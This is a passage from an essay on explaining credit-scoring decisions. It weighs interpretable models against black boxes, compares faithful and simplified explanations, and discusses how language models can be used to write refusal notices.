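Rudin argues that readable models often lose little or no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. Many different models tend to predict about equally well on such inputs, and she expects at least one of them to be simple.

Rudin's example is a short list of rules that could replace COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. She reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses far more information. This counts against COMPAS, but COMPAS is not hard to match, since it is right only about two thirds of the time.

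In a broader and more recent study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This supports Rudin for data like a lender's, though it doesn't show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose. Even if a readable model were right only half a percentage point less often, it would make 5,000 more mistakes per million applicants, and London would say those people were misjudged for the sake of an explanation.

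Interpretable models are harder to use with images and text. A single pixel means nothing, so people can't interpret even a simple sum over pixels. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) note in *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* that transparent models are often less accurate than neural networks when there is plenty of training data.

Leonelli goes further and argues that Rudin's option of using an interpretable model is no longer available in many fields, because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. This is convincing for a benefits office that has to interpret letters and medical reports, but much less so for credit, where the relevant facts are already numbers in a file and SCHUFA has just moved toward a more interpretable model.

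### Readable parts on top of unreadable ones

One compromise is to have a neural network process the image or text and a readable model make the decision. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) had a network rate bird pictures for features that people had named, such as wing colour. A second stage predicted the species from those ratings alone. The best version made slightly more mistakes than an ordinary network.

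Leonelli proposes the Glassbox Framework, which does something similar for language models. A language model reads a benefit claim and extracts facts such as the claimant's income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which facts depend on which, with explicit probabilities, then calculates the result. Experts specify the network in advance. If the extracted facts contradict each other, the network sends a query back to the language model. A rejected claimant could dispute a particular fact or a particular link in the diagram.

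Leonelli illustrates the framework with a scenario, not an experiment, and describes extracting facts from text as the framework's most uncertain step. The explanation is faithful to the reasoning after that step, but it does not show why the language model classified "I help out at my brother's shop" as regular employment.

Ratings can also carry hidden information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a lender uses a neural network to read each applicant's letter and rate her "financial stability" from 0 to 1. A readable formula then multiplies the rating by 100 to get her points. The developers train both stages together to predict defaults. If flagged postcodes help predict defaults, the network may learn to lower the rating by 0.3 whenever a letter contains one. An applicant who would have received 0.8 then gets 0.5 and loses 30 points.

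Her notice truthfully reports a low stability rating, and the postcode appears nowhere in the formula. The label "stability" describes what the developers wanted the rating to measure, but the rating also depends on the postcode. To find this out, the lender would have to change the postcode in the letter and run the network again, so it needs the same perturbation tests as it would for a black box.

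### How a fully readable model can mislead

Even a model with no hidden stage can mislead people if its inputs are closely correlated. Suppose a lender records income twice, from payslips (P) and from bank statements (B), as multiples of the average, and the two figures nearly always match. These formulas then give almost everyone the same score:

score = 560 + 40P

score = 560 + 20P + 20B

score = 560 + 60P − 20B

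Training could produce any of them. With the third formula, a chart would correctly show that income on bank statements lowers the score, and a notice might list it as a reason for refusal. The notice would be faithful to the formula, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the lender had found something wrong with high deposits. The minus sign is an accident of how the model split one influence between two inputs.

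Long lists of rules create a different problem, because each rule applies only to people the earlier rules did not catch. Suppose the thirtieth rule in a lender's list approves anyone with more than $8,000 of card debt. This rule looks absurd by itself, but it may be sensible if the first 29 rules have already dealt with everyone who has missed a payment or has no savings. The true reason for the approval then includes all thirty rules.

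Decision trees have the same problem. In the childcare application data that Maruf and colleagues used, 54 per cent of children who already had good childcare went on the waiting list, and only 11 per cent got priority. But the tree gave priority to almost all children with good childcare if their health was average and their parents' employment was challenging. A parent who knew the general pattern would find that result baffling, even though they could inspect every step.

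### Can people follow a transparent model?

The experiment by Xuan and colleagues found that showing people a model's calculation doesn't ensure that they understand it. Maruf and colleagues wrote explanations for decision trees because a model that a specialist can read may still be unclear to everyone else.

In two studies, people rated explanations of a decision tree's predictions. Participants generally preferred explanations that contrasted the prediction with another possible result over ones that only listed the tree's steps, and they valued the contrast most when the prediction was not what they expected. When they could ask follow-up questions, the most popular was which changes would lead to a particular different prediction. The studies collected opinions about explanations, so they don't show that people understood the contrasts better. They do suggest that a lender with a readable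 model should still write a notice instead of just sending the model.

Understanding a model may not help people catch its mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large error, apparently because they had too much information. A loan applicant checking her own score may look more carefully than a paid participant, but a loan officer checking fifty scores a day may not.

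### When the score is only part of the decision

The score people can see may not be the one their lender used. SCHUFA states that only about 25 per cent of the companies that used its industry scores have switched to the new score, including 8 of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about half to have switched by the end of 2026 and gives companies until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisors and get approval. Until a lender switches, the points a refused applicant sees may faithfully explain a score that played no part in her refusal.

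According to the news item *Bericht*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR found in September 2026 that SCHUFA had also offered a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, using a different calculation that consumers could not see in its app. SCHUFA confirmed that it supplies this score about 300 times a week, compared with roughly 300,000 times for the new main score. It denied having promised a single score, and said it would publish the mortgage score's criteria once that score became relevant to consumers. Some large customers can also buy summarised credit data.

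The mortgage score affects few people so far, but its existence suggests that at least some lenders want more than the 12 criteria provide. Knowing how much better it predicts mortgage defaults would provide direct evidence of how much accuracy the simpler score loses.

Lenders also add their own rules. SCHUFA does not count income among its criteria, though banks usually consider it. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have at least 700 points and €400 left over each month after expenses. The woman with 751 points has a high enough score, but the bank refuses her if she has only €350 left over. Her score is transparent and correct, but it does not explain the refusal. She might wait years for her address to earn more points when she needed another €50 a month. Only the bank can tell her that, because SCHUFA does not know which rules its customers apply.

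## Can one decision be explained truthfully to every audience?

Even a lender that can see exactly how a score was calculated has to decide how much to tell each person. A developer can use the whole calculation, while an applicant may want only a few sentences. The short version can be just as true, though leaving out a factor that counted makes it less complete. It becomes unfaithful if it names a factor that did not count or presents a minor one as the reason.

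### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues borrowed two terms from logic to describe this difference. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete if it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). Soundness is close to what other researchers call faithfulness.

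The researchers built a program that recommended songs by finding listeners with similar tastes and then letting 100 decision trees vote on each song. Seventeen people with no background in computer science received paper explanations of up to eight recommendations and said why they thought the program had picked each song. To make some explanations less sound, the researchers replaced the 100 trees with a single tree that imitated them, or with one rule about a single feature such as loudness. To make some less complete, they left out an overview of the process, the program's confidence and some of the similar listeners.

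| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores for understanding |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly low scores for understanding |
| Low | High | Second-best average understanding, but the three lowest ratings for trust |

Completeness seemed to help people more than soundness did. Kulesza and colleagues therefore suggest that if users don't think full explanations are worth their attention, designers should make them less sound but keep them complete. That may suit a music program, where a mistaken belief does little harm, but it would be bad advice for a lender. An unsound explanation could lead an applicant to spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

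The study is also weak evidence against short, true explanations. It had only four or five people in each group, and it did not test an explanation of one plain, true sentence. Its sound but incomplete explanations still contained several decision trees with up to seven features each.

Participants could hardly tell an unsound explanation from an incomplete one. Their ratings for soundness and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People who saw the single rule trusted it least, and one could not understand why loudness kept coming up. Yet this group rated its explanations as slightly more sound than complete, when they were actually more complete than sound. A reader may sense that something is wrong with an explanation without knowing whether it is false or just leaves something out.

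### Two separate requirements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats understanding and accuracy as separate requirements. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) propose that a system should give explanations, that the intended audience should understand them, that they should correctly reflect how the system produced its output, and that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. They point out that the first two principles alone would allow an explanation that people understand but that misdescribes the system.

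Pinto and Paquette similarly argue that a useful explanation needs a minimum of both faithfulness and intelligibility. On that view, a lender cannot make up for a false reason by writing it clearly. European data protection law also requires both.

Phillips and colleagues allow for simple explanations. They write that a neuroscience professor would describe a new finding in technical detail to a colleague, more simply to a student, and differently again to her parents. They conclude that measures of accuracy should be flexible about the level of detail.

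This is reasonable, but it treats missing detail as a matter of accuracy rather than completeness. If the finding is about memory, the professor can tell her parents "it's about how we remember faces" and leave out nearly everything else, but telling them it is about eyesight would be false, however little detail they wanted. A lender could misuse the same flexibility to defend the card-debt notice as a simplification for laypeople.

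### Three versions of one refusal

The lender could explain the 575-point refusal to its developer like this:

An applicant starts with 600 points, gains 40 for income, and loses 15 for card debt and 50 for a postcode flag. The final score is 575, below the pass mark of 600. The score would be 625 without the postcode flag, 590 without the card debt, and 535 without the income points. Compared with applicants who only just qualified, this applicant scores 10 points higher on income, 5 lower on card debt, and 30 lower on postcode.

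A credit officer who handles questions and reviews needs less arithmetic and more help with what to check:

> She scored 575 and needed 600. The postcode flag took 50 points off her score, and without it she would have qualified. Card debt took off 15 points, but removing it would not have changed the result. Income added 40. The next steps are to check that we have her current address and to ask whether she has information that the score leaves out.

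The applicant's version can omit the numbers:

> We refused your application because our scoring system deducts points for your postcode. Without that deduction, you would have got the loan. Your card debt also counted against you, but paying it off would not have been enough. If we have your address wrong, or you object to our use of postcodes, you can ask for a review.

All three versions share two facts that the calculation confirms. The refusal depended on the postcode, since she would have scored 625 without the flag, and clearing her card debt would have left her at 590. The applicant's version leaves out her income, but every sentence in it is true. If people tend to assume that a refusal means their income was too low, the lender can add that her income counted in her favour.

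One way to check a short version is to imagine its reader going on to the longer ones, which should add detail without contradicting what the short one led her to believe. An applicant who read the postcode notice and then the developer's version would learn only the exact figures, but if she had read the card-debt notice first, she would find that it had misled her.

This check isn't enough. The lender could write only that she would have qualified if her income had earned 25 more points. Nothing in the longer versions contradicts this, but it conceals the postcode's effect. The lender therefore also has to name, in the short version, any factor that changed the decision by itself. In a model with hundreds of small influences there may be no such factor, and then the lender should say so instead of calling one small influence "the reason".

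The lender could also give the applicant all three versions, starting with the shortest. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that people who could reveal details step by step took in much more information than people who read summaries, though both groups found their explanations about equally demanding. People who received all the details at once did not consistently produce better critiques than those who received summaries. The study concerned explanations of training data, so the results may not apply to explanations of refusals.

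Another option is to add a statement that prevents a likely misreading, as the sentence about card debt does. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations for this purpose.

### The case for some inaccuracy

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends partly false explanations against critics such as Rudin, who object that methods like LIME explain a complex model with a simple imitation. Fleisher accepts that the imitation calculates differently from the model and sometimes gives different results. But he argues that these faults don't mean it provides little understanding, since scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults.

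Scientists call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealization. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules do not interact. They do, but the law still relates pressure, volume and temperature well under many conditions. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. It still helps explain how sharing could evolve, by showing that a bat that feeds others does better in the long run if they feed it in return.

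Fleisher argues that idealizations, including LIME's, help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to understand. They can signal that something does not matter by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero. And they can leave out real influences so that people can focus on the ones that interest them. For example, a loan applicant may learn more from hearing that a small rise in income would help than from hearing about an enormous change in her existing loans.

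This is a good answer to the claim that no imitation can provide understanding, but it does not show that the explanations people receive today provide it. Fleisher concedes that methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare.

### Which distortions are harmless?

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but argues that researchers have to show which falsehoods are harmless. Her example of a harmful one comes from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while it assumed that nitrogen from farms spread much further, so it put too much of the blame on farms. The card-debt notice also moves blame from one cause to another.

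Sullivan judges explanations by a strict theory of idealization, under which they may distort only what makes no difference. One of the tests she derives from it treats every factor that an explanation leaves out as irrelevant. The tester removes those factors in every combination, and the decision must always stay the same:

decision without any set of omitted factors = original decision

The table applies this to the two notices in their simplest form, each naming a single reason. Removing a factor means setting its points to zero.

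| Factor named in the notice | Omitted factors removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Income | 535 | Refused |
| Postcode | Card debt | 590 | Refused |
| Postcode | Income and card debt | 550 | Refused |
| Card debt | Income | 535 | Refused |
| Card debt | Postcode | 625 | Approved |
| Card debt | Income and postcode | 585 | Refused |

The postcode notice passes, but the card-debt notice fails because removing the postcode gets her the loan. An ordinary sufficiency test would miss this failure because it removes all the omitted factors at once.

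Sullivan's test has the same practical limits as other removal tests. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, and the result depends on the baseline. If the tester gave the applicant the average 80 income points instead of zero, even the postcode notice would fail the test.

Sullivan also considers a looser rule, which an explanation only has to satisfy with high probability. She thinks it could suit debugging, but notes that users may want the actual reason for a decision instead of the most probable one.

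### The reader cannot tell the difference

Fleisher's argument about obviously false values depends on a "competent user" who recognises them as false. Physicists know that real gas molecules interact, so the gas law does not mislead them. Sullivan observes that many people who receive explanations of AI systems know too little about machine learning to spot the simplifications.

Suppose the loan model deducted 49.6 points for the applicant's postcode, and the lender told her it was 50. The lender's statement is false but harmless, because the difference doesn't affect anything she could do or dispute. But she can't distinguish it from the card-debt notice by reading them, since both describe a calculation she can't see. The lender can tell them apart by running the model, so it should have to show that its simplifications are harmless.

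Leaving out real influences is riskier still. If the applicant only wants to know how to get a loan next year, it may be sensible to tell her about her income instead of her postcode. Sullivan accepts that advice on recourse may omit or distort the main reason for a decision, as long as the lender makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining why it refused her. The lender can therefore put "You would qualify if your income earned 25 more points" under "What you can do", but not under "Why we refused you".

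### True statements that people misread

People usually explain behaviour by intentions, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people explain models the same way. Someone who notices that a translation program always translates "doctor" as male may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. An explanation can correctly describe the causes of an output and still mislead if the model does not behave as the reader assumes. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation that avoids this problem "aligned" as well as faithful.

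They illustrate the problem with an imaginary film review in which the reviewer praises a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. One part of a system picks out words, and another classifies the review from those words alone. The first part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes on only "disappointed", and the second part classifies the review as negative. The second part did receive only that word, but a reader would think the system had given too much weight to a mild complaint. In fact, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the result positive.

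Refusal notices can mislead in the same way. "You have too much card debt" suggests that somebody compared the applicant's debt with what she could afford, but the loan model deducts the same 15 points however much she earns. "Our scoring system deducts points for card debt" is less likely to mislead her.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose that a system first classify the full text, then select some words as evidence and check that these words alone produce the same result. Readers could then correctly take the words as support for the decision, but not as the whole basis for it. This would not be enough for the loan, because card debt alone also produces a refusal.

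They also suggest, more usefully here, that an explanation should make its comparison explicit, because people normally want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Card debt explains why the applicant scored 575 instead of 590, but not why the lender refused her instead of approving her.

### Explanations that make sense of a decision

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that AI systems should explain decisions in terms that suit their users. In their example, a system recommends changing a patient's medication and lists SHAP values of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. A nurse or doctor can't learn from these numbers why the change makes clinical sense. Under what they call "Explanatory AI", a language model would provide that context and adapt it to the reader, explaining why a decision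 makes sense instead of how the algorithm reached it.

They present this as a complement to existing methods. Part of the proposal is to prioritize plausibility in context over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate. Leaving out detail makes an explanation less complete, but not necessarily false.

Anyone who asks "Why does this make sense?" assumes that the decision does make sense. A language model could write a convincing paragraph about kidney function even if the system had relied on something irrelevant. A doctor could at least compare the recommended dose with a treatment guideline, but the refused applicant has no similar way to check the explanation she is given. A false explanation about card debt would make more sense to her than the true one about her postcode.

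Meske and colleagues recognise that designers need to keep these explanations faithful. Their proposal draws on earlier research and on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. Interviews can show what people want from an explanation, but they can't measure how often a language model would misstate the reasons for a decision.

### Turning numbers into sentences

Combining the two approaches means giving a language model the feature attributions and asking it to write them up. For example, given the loan model's figures, it might write, "Your card debt is high for your income, which is modest, and recent late payments also counted against you." The lender can then compare this sentence with the figures.

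| Factor | Points | Claim in the text | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +40 | Counted against her | Reversed |
| Card debt | −15 | Main reason, judged against her income | Exaggerated, with an invented comparison |
| Postcode | −50 | None | Dropped |
| Late payments | Not in the model | Counted against her | Added |

A person or a second language model can list the factors in each text, with their direction and order, and a simple program can compare the list with the attributions. The second model may misread the text, so people should check a sample. Invented context, such as "high for your income", is harder to catch than a wrong sign because it sounds like an ordinary description of debt.

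ChatGPT made additions of this kind in the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues. It was supposed to explain the influence of one line of lyrics, but sometimes also praised the singer's delivery.

Even if the text matches the attributions, the attributions may not match the model. If 95 per cent of attributions were right and 95 per cent of texts reported them correctly, about 90 per cent of notices would be right on both counts, assuming the errors were independent. So the lender also has to test the finished notice against the model.

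To explain a model with three inputs, the lender hardly needs a language model. The lender can write one sentence for each factor and each direction, test whether people understand them, and have a program insert the right ones. The notices would be less fluent, but they could not include a made-up late payment. A language model would be more useful for answering the applicant's follow-up questions, because the lender cannot prepare every answer in advance. The lender would then have to check the answers before she relied on them, or have the language model run the scoring model for each question and report the result.
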